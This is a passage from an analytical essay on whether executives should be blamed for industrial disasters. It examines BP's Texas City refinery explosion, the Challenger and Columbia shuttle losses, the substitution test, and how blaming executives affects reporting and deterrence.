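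Workers can quickly learn what their superiors will tolerate by watching what happens when someone asks to stop a job. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 collected many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted because "the unit cannot come down now". An investigator could test such stories against records of how often workers asked for a shutdown and how often managers agreed.

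### The warnings and who received them

BP's staff and consultants repeatedly warned about the refinery's condition from 2002 onwards. The table lists the main warnings in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's account.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study counted over 80 releases of oil or gas in 2000–2001, raised the possibility of a major incident, and recommended $235 million more for maintenance | Executives in London | In October the vice president for refining told the heads of business units that refining was in financial "crisis mode" |
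| October 2002 | BP analysts linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending | BP Group managers | In 2003 site managers began a programme mainly for docks, tanks and utilities, not process units |
| September 2003 | An audit judged the equipment to be in poor condition and the budgets too small for the known risks | Site leaders, then BP's internal auditors in London, who reviewed it with 34 other audits | The head of refining and marketing told business units to review compliance with rules that mostly concerned personal safety |
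| September 2004 | A presentation classed Texas City as high risk for process safety | BP's refining leadership | Early in 2005 the site made completing process safety tasks one of its goals |
| Late 2004 | The head of the refinery argued that a 25 percent budget cut for 2005 was too deep | Refining executives | They restored less than half of the cut |
| February 2005 | Managers presented the consultants' findings on budget cuts, production pressure and training, and graded the availability of equipment "D" | Two vice presidents | Site managers proposed restoring another $41 million in the 2006 budget; the explosion came five weeks later |

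Browne's responsibility is less clear than that of the refining executives. BP's policy required refinery heads to send him annual safety reports, but in practice the reports went to refining staff, who merged them with others and passed them up to be merged again. Browne has some defence, because the summary he received for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and omitted that year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

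The head of refining and marketing has a much weaker defense. He visited the refinery in July 2004, and that October he and other senior executives watched a presentation on the deaths that included photographs of the victims. The agency also found that at least one member of BP's executive board had received the audits and studies.

Even Browne's defence is limited, because BP's leaders had decided what the reports should contain. Group policy required refineries to report injuries and days away from work, but no explicit measures of process safety. Injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, since most injuries come from falls and other small accidents. In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever. The executive in charge of refining safety later said that senior leaders had considered intervening further there and decided against it because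 injury rates had improved.

BP had already been warned about relying on these figures. In 2000 its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents. Browne told staff in the company magazine that October that BP would learn from them. British regulators published a report in 2003, and three senior BP engineers wrote in 2004 that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. They also wrote that cost pressure at Grangemouth had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking". A cost target can therefore weaken both the equipment and the feedback from which an executive would learn of the problem.

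On the agency's recommendation, BP funded a separate panel, led by James Baker, that examined all five of BP's US refineries and found "material deficiencies" in safety at each. The Baker panel concluded that BP had missed an opportunity after Grangemouth to make changes across the company. It also counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997. The panel's findings show a wider pattern but do not establish what led to the 2005 explosion at Texas City, because its remit did not include the causes of that explosion.

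### Where the chain depends on inference

Documents support several parts of the chain. Browne ordered the 1999 cut, and the refinery carried out most of it. Its managers removed a control board operator and reduced training. Refining executives received warnings and then asked for another cut.

The link between those decisions and the events of 23 March is less certain. A second operator might have noticed that liquid was flowing in but not out. But that person would have seen the same false reading, on a control panel that did not show the two flows together. The level gauge was wrong because someone had set it using outdated data sheets, probably from 1975. Supervisors knew the gauge was faulty and still signed off the equipment checks. The agency took this as a sign of production pressure, which is plausible but is still an interpretation.

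The trailers' location is even harder to connect to a budget. Managers had put them close to the unit after a siting analysis that missed the danger, and industry guidelines also underestimated how badly an explosion would damage trailers at those distances. The explosion might have killed far fewer people if the trailers had been elsewhere, but nothing in the agency's account ties their location to the 1999 order.

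Some of the decay also predated BP's ownership. The refinery's fixed costs fell by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999, and Amoco owned it for most of those years. Browne ordered his cut on top of that decline, at a plant already in disrepair.

The executives also have a financial defense. An industry benchmarking firm found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, so someone in London comparing refineries could have concluded that it had enough money. Total maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004. But much of the increase paid for unplanned shutdowns and breakdowns, and the refinery ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was available. Old equipment can be expensive to maintain because it keeps failing, so an executive who looked only at total spending would have mistaken the cost of breakdowns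 for money spent on preventing them.

BP rejected the claim that budget cuts had harmed safety. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a company spokesman noted that BP's own accident investigation had not identified funding decisions as root causes. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) adds that BP disagreed with parts of the agency's report without saying which. BP had an obvious interest in denying that the cuts had harmed safety, and its own analysts had written in 2002 that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked" to lower maintenance spending. Their judgment is especially useful because they made it more than two years before the explosion, so hindsight could not have influenced it.

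The records are therefore strong evidence that executives' decisions made the refinery more dangerous, but weaker evidence that the 1999 order caused this explosion. They do not show that anyone in London expected it.

### Financial pressure and injuries across companies

One refinery cannot show whether financial pressure generally makes work more dangerous, so researchers have combined injury records with financial data from many companies. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines what happens when managers try to reach the profits that stock market analysts have forecast. It uses injury and illness records for individual workplaces from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, to compare companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

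*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' own summary of their study, reports an injury rate roughly 12 percent higher in companies that only just met their earnings forecasts than in other companies. If the other companies had 50 injuries a year for every 1,000 workers, these would have about 56.

Earlier research had found that companies in this narrow band more often manage their earnings, meaning that they take unusual steps to reach a target. Caskey and Ozel found that the higher injury rates were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. These resemble the budget and staffing decisions at Texas City. The association was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in companies with many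 government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. Managers seem to protect workers better when injuries cost the company more, which suggests that they have some choice about how they reach a target.

The comparison is limited because the researchers could not randomly assign companies to just reach their forecasts or beat them comfortably. A company with a sudden rush of orders might just reach its forecast and also have more injuries because everyone is busy, even if no executive decided to take a risk. Some companies that missed their forecasts had presumably tried just as hard to reach them, which would make the measured difference too small. The data also do not show who ordered the extra work. Caskey and Ozel describe both managers and employees losing sight of safety, without singling out chief executives.

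Refinery explosions are too rare to study statistically in the way that falls and strains can be. Texas City had its lowest injury rate in the year before the explosion, so a study of injury rates would have missed the danger. The 12 percent figure is therefore good evidence that financial targets can affect everyday safety, but only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

However, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. Those companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because analysts may encourage good management in general while pressure to meet a particular quarterly forecast encourages shortcuts. But it counts against the idea that stock market scrutiny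 forces executives to cut safety.

### How an executive's position differs from an operator's

The control board operator at Texas City could open a valve or ask a colleague for help, but he couldn't hire a second operator, postpone the cut in training or replace the blowdown drum. Browne could set a budget target for every BP refinery, and he wanted $1.4 billion in savings from refining and marketing worldwide over three years. His decision affected people at plants he might never visit, including contractors who had no part in running the unit.

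Executives also usually have more time to decide than operators do. The operator had a few hours, was working from false readings, and had worked long shifts for weeks. The 1999 target covered results two years ahead, and refining executives proposed the 2005 cuts in late 2004, so they had time to ask each refinery what it would have to give up. Executives have many other decisions to make and may give a single refinery only minutes of their attention, but they can ask other people to study a problem, as BP's vice president for refining did in 2002.

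Operators mostly depend on instruments that other people chose and maintained. Executives also depend on information from other people, but they can change what those people report. They can ask for different measures, send auditors or speak directly to engineers. They can also discourage bad news. In *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much* (Kerin, 2024), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes heavy pressure on subordinates to give the assurances their superiors expect. He adds that company boards sometimes avoid looking closely because they fear personal liability. An executive's ignorance may therefore result partly from their own choices, which is much less likely for an operator with a faulty gauge.

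Executives tend to gain more than site staff from taking a risk, and they bear less of the physical danger. Texas City's bonus plan also rewarded site staff when costs fell, but they worked beside the equipment. In *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses That Contribute to Disaster*, Hopkins objects that top executives' long-term bonuses typically depend on about three years of profit and take no account of safety. Three years is short compared with the time equipment takes to decay. An executive who earned such a bonus for savings made in 1999 could have collected it in 2002, three years before the explosion. Hopkins wants companies to make a senior executive responsible for major risks, with no production targets and a duty to report to both the chief executive and the board. He defines accountability as having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences if the explanation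 is poor.

### Authority and responsibility

Safety researchers often complain that organisations hold people responsible for results they lack the authority to control. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, call this a responsibility-authority double bind. Dekker and Leveson defend the surgeon on the same grounds. The same complaint applies to the Texas City operator, who was responsible for three units but had no say over how many people ran them.

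The complaint still partly applies higher up. BP made the head of each refinery responsible for safety there, but refining executives controlled much of the money. When the head of the Texas City refinery asked them to restore the 2005 budget, he got back less than half of the cut. He was therefore responsible for more than he controlled, but he still had authority over a good deal, including how the refinery investigated accidents and whether it enforced its own start-up rules.

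The complaint mostly fails when applied to Browne's budget decisions. BP's board of directors gave him the authority to run the company's businesses and set only very general limits on him concerning safety. He passed responsibility for safety down to the divisions and refineries while setting a cost target for all of them. In doing so, he created for others the mismatch that Dekker and Leveson object to. Pressure from shareholders and rivals may have narrowed his choices, but he still had the authority to set a smaller target or to exempt a refinery in poor repair.

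The complaint is stronger about things Browne could not reasonably have supervised. He did not decide where to put the trailers or whether to sign off a gauge. The complaint is only partly right about the missing information, since he could have demanded better reports but could not have known everything his staff had left out. Whether he should have demanded them depends on what he had already learned from Grangemouth.

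### Influence over conditions and control over outcomes

Critics of blaming executives can accept most of this and still object that executives influence conditions but do not control outcomes. Woods and colleagues begin their book with a parable in which an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some enlightened people tell the managers and designers that they created the conditions for the mistake. The managers protest that they did not enter the number, had deadlines and budgets to meet, and did not know what the consequences would be. When someone reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, they have no good answer, and the parable ends in confusion.

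Texas City partly supports the managers in the parable. Browne's target applied to all of BP's refineries, and one refinery head thought it unsafe after years of cuts and refused to meet it in full. The same instruction therefore had different effects depending on who received it. The other refineries also had serious safety problems, but none had an accident like this one. At Texas City the outcome depended on a closed valve, an inaccurate gauge, an idling truck and occupied trailers, all in the same place on the same afternoon. Browne made a disaster more likely, but he could not have known when or where it would happen.

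But the operator did not control the outcome either. He controlled a valve, and a false reading misled him about what would happen if he left it closed. If people are not to blame for outcomes they don't control, then he is not to blame, and an executive deserves no more leniency than he does. It is fairer to compare what each of them did control. For an executive, this includes the size of a cut, the terms of a bonus and the contents of a safety report.

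BP's executives could have found out more about the consequences of their spending cuts, so they have a weaker excuse for not knowing than managers who had no way to find out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they had made the cuts without assessing how they would affect safety. An assessment could not have predicted the events of 23 March 2005, but it could have identified which refineries were already in disrepair and what each planned to stop doing. BP's analysts did this kind of work for Texas City in 2002, three years after Browne had ordered the cut.

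## Would another executive have decided differently?

Browne had the authority to set BP a smaller savings target in 1999, but another chief executive might not have done so either. If almost anyone running the company that year would have ordered much the same cut, the job and its pressures best explain the cut. If many competent people would have exempted the refineries in poor repair, or first asked what work each refinery would stop doing, it mattered that Browne had the job.

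Just-culture policies for front-line staff include a version of this question, called the substitution test. According to *Consequences 2*, part of an online guide to just culture, Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at the airline Aer Lingus, proposed the test in 1995. When one person's unsafe act clearly contributed to an event, the people judging it imagine someone from the same work area with comparable qualifications in that person's place, and ask whether the replacement would probably have done the same.

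EPUT, a National Health Service trust in Essex, has released a flowchart for managers to follow after a patient safety incident. In the substitution test, managers ask whether others "from the same peer group" would have behaved the same way, whether the person missed training that colleagues received, and whether senior staff failed to supervise. If any answer is yes, singling out the individual "is unlikely to be appropriate", and investigators should look for wider action, which "may include, but not be limited to, the individual". Investigators can therefore still include what a nurse did in their account, even when singling her out would be unfair.

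### Applying the test to a chief executive

Johnston's test suits jobs that many people do. A hospital can check, rather than imagine, how other nurses on the same ward handle the same drug, but a chief executive has no colleagues in the same job. Boards also choose chief executives partly for their plans. A board that wants lower costs will probably appoint someone who promises them, and if that person leaves, it will look for someone similar. In that case, finding that another executive would have made the same decision is evidence about the board as well as the job.

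The answer also depends on when the imagined replacement takes over. Anyone who replaced Browne early in 2005 would have read the same misleading safety summary for 2004, so Browne passes the test easily. But a replacement who arrived in late 2000, just after the accidents at Grangemouth, would have had more than four years to make refineries report leaks and overdue inspections.

The later we imagine a replacement taking over, the better the original executive looks, because more of that executive's own decisions count as fixed circumstances. The timing matters much less for an operator. An operator at Texas City would have had the same faulty gauge whichever day he started. For an executive, the investigator should imagine the replacement taking over before the disputed decisions, including decisions about what subordinates had to report.

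If most peers would have done the same, where the investigator looks next also depends on the person's rank. If most nurses would have confused two similar bottles, the investigator turns to whoever buys or stores the bottles, and that person can change them. If most chief executives would have cut maintenance, the investigator turns to the board, but also to things the chief executive controls, such as the bonus plan. A practice can also be common among executives and still be bad. If every chief executive in an industry judged safety by injury rates, each could pass the test by pointing to the others.

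### What limits an executive's choice

Suppose the company that runs the invented chemical plant has a large bank loan, and the bank can demand early repayment if profits fall below a set level. A competitor has cut its prices, and the owners want a higher dividend. The board gives the chief executive a savings target. Any replacement would face the same target and might soon lose the job for ignoring it.

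But neither the bank nor the owners told the chief executive to take an operator off the night shift. The company could have closed a product line that was losing money, postponed a new office or asked the owners to accept a smaller dividend. Almost any replacement would have had to save money somewhere, but far fewer might have cut the night shift at a plant with faulty alarms. An executive who says "anyone would have done the same" may be right about how much had to be saved but wrong about where, so an investigator has to ask about the amount and the choice of cut separately. This distinction fits Caskey and Ozel's finding that pressure to meet profit forecasts was less closely linked to injuries where injuries cost employers more.

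*Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of failed organisations, gives a more formal account of how pressure can produce a bad decision. In its model, someone with wide discretion and large rewards for short-term results chooses projects that look safe and pay quickly but expose the organisation to a small chance of catastrophe. The paper's example is the insurer AIG, which nearly collapsed in the financial crisis. Anyone in the model who faces those rewards makes the same choice, so the answer to the substitution test is yes by construction. The model shows that incentives alone could lead to such a decision, but it cannot show that a different chief executive of AIG would have made the same choice.

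Garicano and Rayo use their cases "as parables rather than as direct evidence of causal links", and they warn that failed companies may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. They also decline to guess whether a lack of leadership led an organisation to adopt a bad structure, because there is seldom evidence of what its designers were thinking.

Regulators ought to counter this pressure by making careless decisions expensive for every company in an industry. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought business regulation in the United States "relatively ineffective" compared with other industrialised countries. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), an essay on his work, attributes this to economic and political power. Industries influence the government or lobby legislators until the agencies meant to oversee them serve their interests, and many commissioners sympathise with the businesses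 they regulate.

A weak regulator gives an executive some defence, since any replacement would have met just as little resistance. But the defence is less convincing if the executive's own company lobbied to weaken the regulator. The executive then helped to create the circumstances, as Browne did with BP's safety reports.

Executives also depend on what subordinates choose to tell them. Garicano and Rayo describe employees who hide compromising information from their boss to protect the boss from the consequences of knowing it. They think this probably happened to the US President over the harsh interrogation of prisoners. A replacement would hear no more than the original boss did, unless employees believed the new one really wanted to know. The investigator therefore needs to find out how the executive treated people who brought bad news.

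### Who presses on the owners?

The people who put pressure on executives are under pressure themselves. A fund manager who holds the company's shares may lose clients if the fund does worse than its rivals, and those clients may be saving for retirement. From the investors' position, the chief executive is at the sharp end of the capital market, because he deals directly with the factories and staff while distant institutions supply the money and demand a return. Dekker's arguments about pilots would then apply to him too. His decisions made sense given what the market rewarded, and the next person in the job would face the same pressure.

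Gonin, Palazzo and Hoffrage argue in *Neither Bad Apple nor Bad Barrel* that the debate over bad apples (individuals) and bad barrels (companies) has neglected the larder, meaning the society in which companies operate. In their view, social norms used to restrain self-interest in business, but three developments have weakened those norms in recent decades. Specialisation lets managers treat anything except profit as someone else's job, individualisation leaves people with fewer shared moral customs, and globalisation puts companies partly beyond the reach of national law. They cite studies in which economics and business students behaved more selfishly than other students, apparently because of what they had learned in class.

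The student studies are only indirect evidence about executives, and selfish students may also be more likely to choose business courses. A larger problem is that all companies in a country share much the same social context, so if globalisation made executives more selfish, it did so at companies with and without disasters. It could help explain why scandals became more common, if they did, but not why one company had a scandal and another did not.

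The regress weakens any claim that an executive was the sole cause of a disaster, because the owners' demand for a higher dividend is also part of the explanation. But that demand affected the control room only through the chief executive's decision about where to save. If we leave out that decision, we can't explain how the demand led to a single operator on the night shift.

If pressure from above removed a person's part in what happened, it would also remove the part of the owners and fund managers. The critics of blaming executives do not want that result, because they want someone to change the conditions. People further from the plant also usually know less about it. A saver with a pension has never heard of the night shift, and a fund manager probably has not either. The chief executive may be the most senior person who could both find out about the alarms and act on them.

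### The decision to launch *Challenger*

The central question in a long dispute about the space shuttle *Challenger* is whether other people in the same positions would have acted differently. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA is a government agency, so Congress and the White House have the role that owners and lenders have in a company.

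A presidential commission found that, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had argued against launching in very cold weather. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center overrode them. The public concluded that the Marshall managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same belief but gave it up after working through the original documents in the National Archives. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) calls the launch "a mistake, not misconduct". The managers had followed every NASA rule on launch decisions. They also had a safer option that same day, because each launch had a morning and an afternoon window, and forecasters expected the afternoon to be between 40 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Vaughan reasons that managers who believed the morning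 launch was unsafe would have waited until the afternoon.

Her explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they first saw as a warning. The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a booster came back with damaged ones, they analysed the damage, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and approved the next flight. That decision became the precedent for later ones. The same Thiokol engineers who objected in January 1986 had repeatedly recommended flying in the years before.

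Vaughan also explains why the warnings seemed unimportant at the time. After a damaged flight, engineers would fix a problem, such as lint on a ring, and several clean flights would follow. The worst damage before *Challenger* came in January 1985 after three very cold nights, but nobody had proof that cold was the cause or expected such weather again. By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had predicted this erosion, so they took it as a sign that they understood the joint, though it looks alarming to outsiders.

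On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone for two hours. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53 degrees. Their hurriedly prepared charts included data suggesting the rings would hold at 30 degrees and data showing problems at 75. The Marshall managers attacked the analysis angrily. Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk among themselves, and four of their managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed and someone at Marshall asked for further comments, nobody spoke. The engineers did not know that the senior Marshall manager had been making a list of people to call in order to stop the launch.

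On the substitution test, Vaughan comes close to saying without qualification that another executive would have made the same decision. She writes that such a mistake "could happen in any organization". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) quotes a similar line from her book, that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced".

Vaughan makes the general case in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. She argues against what she calls the amoral calculator model, in which managers break rules after weighing the likely gain against the likely penalty. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public organisations that found careful weighing in only two. But she also reports contrary evidence, all from companies. Chief executives in the American electrical industry admitted they knew their price-fixing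 was illegal and harmful. Ford documents showed executives comparing the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a sum of money for the people it would kill. Her conclusion therefore seems better supported for engineers and managers at NASA than for chief executives in general.

### Vaughan on the people at the top

Vaughan does not excuse everyone at NASA, although the phrase "normalisation of deviance" might suggest that she does. She thinks the investigation concentrated on the Marshall managers, who were middle managers, while NASA's top administrators escaped attention. In her account, leaders at NASA and at the US Forest Service are "irrevocably responsible for safety", because their decisions about goals, money and staff affect the choices of everyone below them.

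She lists many things the top administrators did. They won approval for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which made frequent launches necessary. They promised more flights each year than NASA's resources could support. After the fourth flight they declared the shuttle operational, meaning that its test period was over, so engineers could not run the development tests that might have explained the erosion. They also put civilians on flights to persuade the public that the shuttle was safe. They talked about safety throughout, but their decisions led staff to believe that the schedule mattered more.

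The case against NASA's administrators resembles the case against BP's executives. The people on the telephone call inherited a schedule, an approved design and years of precedents, as almost anyone in their place would have. The administrators had made several of the decisions that produced those conditions. Critics of blaming executives can therefore cite Vaughan to defend the Marshall managers, but not the administrators.

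### Allinson and Perrow

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a long review of Vaughan's book on *Challenger*, Allinson (1998) objects even to the word "mistake". He thinks it suggests something small and harmless and hides who was accountable. He also finds evidence against her conclusion in her own book, where she writes that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system". He thinks purposefully weakening a safety system cannot be part of an ordinary mistake.

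Allinson points to choices that others could have made differently. NASA chose Thiokol's booster design from four companies' submissions, although it had ranked lowest for engineering and Lockheed's had ranked highest. In 1984, NASA's safety advisory panel warned top administrators that the shuttle was not an operational system. The rankings and the warning are good evidence for the substitution test, because they show that competent people had put a safer judgment in writing well before the accident. Both concern the top of the agency, where Vaughan also finds fault, so she and Allinson disagree less about the administrators than Allinson's tone suggests.

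Some of his other evidence is weaker. He relies on senior managers who swore that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' objections. They testified after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else. Even if their testimony is true, it mainly shows that better information would have stopped the launch. These managers had previously approved flights with known erosion, on the advice of the same engineers.

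Allinson also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman used past performance to estimate it at about 1 in 100. He rejected the argument that erosion only a third of the way through the O-rings left a safety margin. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, he said, the design has failed. Feynman made these points in hindsight, but the flight records he used were available before the launch.

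Vaughan and Allinson do disagree about the Marshall managers. Vaughan thinks it important that the managers broke no rules when they kept the dispute from their superiors. Allinson replies that "urgent conditions cry out for rules to be violated", and that nobody told the astronauts about the risk. Vaughan's evidence explains why the managers did not see the situation as urgent, but it does not settle whether they should have, since everyone in a group can make the same poor judgment.

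Neither of them can easily cite Perrow for support. He invented the idea of the "normal accident", which people cannot entirely prevent because the parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody expects. A copy of Wikipedia called Knowledge (XXG) quotes his 2012 description of it as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe". According to Allinson, Perrow does not count *Challenger* as a normal accident, though some of his followers do and Vaughan's readers might expect him to.

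Perrow also treated executive failure as its own category. In *The Next Catastrophe*, he subtitled the chapter *The Enduring Sources of Failure* "Organizational, Executive, and Regulatory". By listing executive failure separately from organisational failure, he implied that some bad decisions at the top are more than a product of the organisation. In the title of an earlier chapter, on nuclear plants, he asks whether terrorists are as dangerous as management.

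An investigator who starts from power, as Perrow does when he writes about regulators, would interpret the telephone call differently from Vaughan. The engineers could only object, while their managers could overrule them, and Marshall was an important customer. Everyone on the call may have shared beliefs about acceptable risk, but some had less power to act on their doubts. Vaughan records all this and calls the effect of hierarchy devastating, but treats it as one influence among several. The more weight an investigator gives hierarchy, the more it matters who held the senior positions that night.

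### From *Challenger* to *Columbia*

NASA later provided something close to a real substitution test. After the *Challenger* disaster, the managers the commission had criticised moved to other posts or retired early. NASA brought astronauts into management, kept better records of faults and moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters. Seventeen years later it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing during launch. Foam had been striking shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and engineers had come to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue.

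Vaughan's *System Effects* finds nearly identical organisational causes in the two accidents. In both, engineers reinterpreted a recurring fault as acceptable, the schedule left no time to study ambiguous problems thoroughly, and top administrators depended on the project teams for information. The administrators received the engineers' conclusion that it was safe to fly through four levels of formal review, although nobody hid the foam or the erosion from them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Another administrator would have received the same conclusion from the same reviews.

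At a NASA lunch after the second investigation, a woman told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine. Vaughan describes two administrators who drew a different lesson. They came up to her after a talk at NASA headquarters and said they had noticed that before each accident, an engineer had pushed hard to prevent it and then backed down when managers resisted. They asked why replacing those two engineers was not the solution.

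*Columbia* is strong evidence that replacing the Marshall managers did not remove the danger, but it is weaker evidence about executives, because NASA had replaced the people who approved the launch while the schedule and budget still came from Congress, the White House and the agency's own leaders. Vaughan says NASA's leaders could not control these outside pressures, and at one point she calls the agency "essentially powerless". Funding rose after *Challenger* and then fell again, and a new commitment to build the International Space Station made the schedule urgent once more.

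But NASA's leaders chose how to respond to the cuts. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency in the 1990s, responded with smaller programmes and the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", which Vaughan thinks had strong effects on the culture. NASA also reduced its safety staff and passed more safety work to contractors, as it had before *Challenger*. After *Columbia*, when money was short again, the agency tried to match its goals to its resources by phasing out the Hubble telescope programme and planning to retire the shuttle. So a NASA administrator could respond to a small budget by cutting goals instead of safety staff. But this was easier just after a disaster, when an official board had told the agency to match its goals to its money, so it doesn't show that Goldin could have done the same without a recent disaster.

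The *Columbia* board spread responsibility more widely than the earlier commission had. It wrote that past decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had set the accident in motion. It also wrote of leaders in general: "Leaders create culture. It is their responsibility to change it". The board saw no conflict between explaining the accident by the whole system and assigning a duty to the people at the top. However, its agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory, since she worked on its staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents.

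### Finding out what others would have done

Even without an identical case to study, investigators can compare an executive with others who faced similar pressures, such as earlier holders of the post. Managers at the Texas City refinery had already made deep cuts under Amoco, before Browne's target applied there. This is some evidence that the oil business of the 1990s pushed executives towards such cuts, and it makes Browne look less unusual.

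People who refused are evidence that another executive might have decided differently. The BP refinery head who refused to meet the 1999 target in full was under much the same pressure as the others and had less power to resist it than Browne did. His refusal shows that a competent manager at BP could see the danger without hindsight. It does not prove that he would have set a different target as chief executive, because he did not have to face BP's shareholders.

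The same caution applies to engineers who propose an expensive repair but do not have to find the money for it. Their proposal proves that someone recognised the danger and that a remedy existed. To show that another executive would have paid for the repair, an investigator would want examples of decisions by people who also had to balance a budget. A rival company that paid for a similar repair in a bad financial year would be a good example, provided its plants had similar hazards.

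Evidence of this kind will rarely give a plain yes or no. Suppose ten companies face the same pressure to save money, and seven of their chief executives would cut the night shift. The pressure explains a good deal, but the other three would have found the money elsewhere, so each of the seven still made a choice that others in the same position did not make. Replacing one of the seven with one of the three would protect one plant. If the banks and owners relaxed their demands enough that the number cutting the shift fell from seven to three, four plants would be safer. Someone trying to prevent accidents across the industry therefore has good reason to start with the pressure, but explaining why one particular plant had a single operator that night still requires knowing what its chief executive decided.

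## What blaming executives does to reporting, deterrence and learning

Suppose an investigator has shown that a chief executive cut the night shift when others in the job would have saved the money elsewhere. Blaming the executive could still be a mistake if it made the next accident more likely. Dekker makes a similar practical argument against punishing operators, which is that people who expect punishment stop reporting, and the organisation loses information it needs. If this also holds at the top of a company, it could be a reason not to punish even a careless executive, because the argument does not depend on whether anyone deserves punishment.

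### How punishment stops reports at the sharp end

An operator on the day shift at the invented chemical plant silences the wrong alarm, notices ten minutes later and corrects the mistake. Nothing leaks, and nobody else knows. If she reports it, engineers may discover that two buttons look alike and move one of them. But if she could lose her job for reporting it, she has a good reason to keep quiet, and she is unlikely to be found out. If she does keep quiet, the buttons stay where they are, and the next operator who confuses them may not notice in time.

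In *The Criminalization of Human Error in Aviation and Healthcare*, Dekker (2011) reviews prosecutions that followed professional mistakes and argues that they threaten safety because they suppress voluntary reports. Professionals who fear prosecution do not disclose near misses, accident investigators find it harder to get information, and the people on trial suffer serious psychological harm. He attributes the trend toward prosecution to greater awareness of risk, less tolerance of failure and pressure from the media.

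The argument that punishment silences people is strongest for mistakes that only one person knows about, like the day-shift operator's. It is weaker where the company already has the information, as BP did in its computer records of start-ups at Texas City. People also stay silent for other reasons. BP's engineers blamed cost pressure for the silence at Grangemouth, so employees might still report very little even if their company promised never to punish anyone.

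### What an executive can keep secret

A chief executive can hardly cut a budget in secret, because other people have to calculate the saving, carry it out and live with the result, and most of them write something down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board could therefore reconstruct BP's 1999 cost-cutting target, the bonus plan and the later warnings from documents and hundreds of witnesses, and it would have known about the cuts even if every senior executive had refused to speak.

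They would have known less about the reasons. Only the executive can say which alternatives seemed realistic, which line of a long summary caught their attention, or what a director said in a private conversation. Dekker's method depends on this information, and an executive who expects a lawsuit will probably give guarded answers prepared with a lawyer. Fear of blame among executives therefore mainly makes it harder to find out why a decision was made, whereas fear among frontline workers may prevent the company from ever learning that anything happened.

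Executives who fear being blamed for an accident can also put less in writing beforehand, or discourage others from doing so. A manager who emails the chief executive about faulty sensors creates evidence that the chief executive knew. If the chief executive phones back and asks the manager not to put such things in emails, other managers will soon hear about it. The threat of blame for one person at the top can therefore silence many people lower down, even though nobody has threatened to prosecute them. An investigator can look for signs of this, such as a sudden drop in written warnings while the equipment was getting worse.

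### Whether fear makes leaders ask or look away

If the law punishes only executives who knew about a danger, an executive who fears punishment is safer not finding out, and Hopkins has described boards that avoid finding out. Ignorance no longer protects executives if the law also punishes those who failed to make reasonable inquiries.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, combines the two approaches. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood. On its own, that requirement would favour officers who knew very little. But they must also take responsibility for the internal controls meant to bring them the relevant information, and state that they have evaluated them.

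Before certifying figures, an officer can question the people who compiled them. It is quicker to have those people and their subordinates sign similar certificates. The officer then has many signed assurances but may know no more than before. BP's annual safety reports reached Browne in much the same way.

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most Australian states have adopted, applies a duty of inquiry to physical safety. Company officers must exercise due diligence, which includes taking reasonable steps to keep their knowledge of safety up to date and to understand the hazards of the business. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the company has the resources to control those hazards and that it receives and acts on information about incidents, and to verify that it does these things. A court can convict an officer of breaching the duty even if no accident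 has occurred. Under such a law, a prosecutor could have asked what Browne did to check the safety summary he received for 2004.

A statute of this kind removes the legal advantage of not knowing, but officers might just commission more reports instead of asking better questions. To find out, researchers have to study what executives do once they are personally accountable, and several regulators have tried this with bankers.

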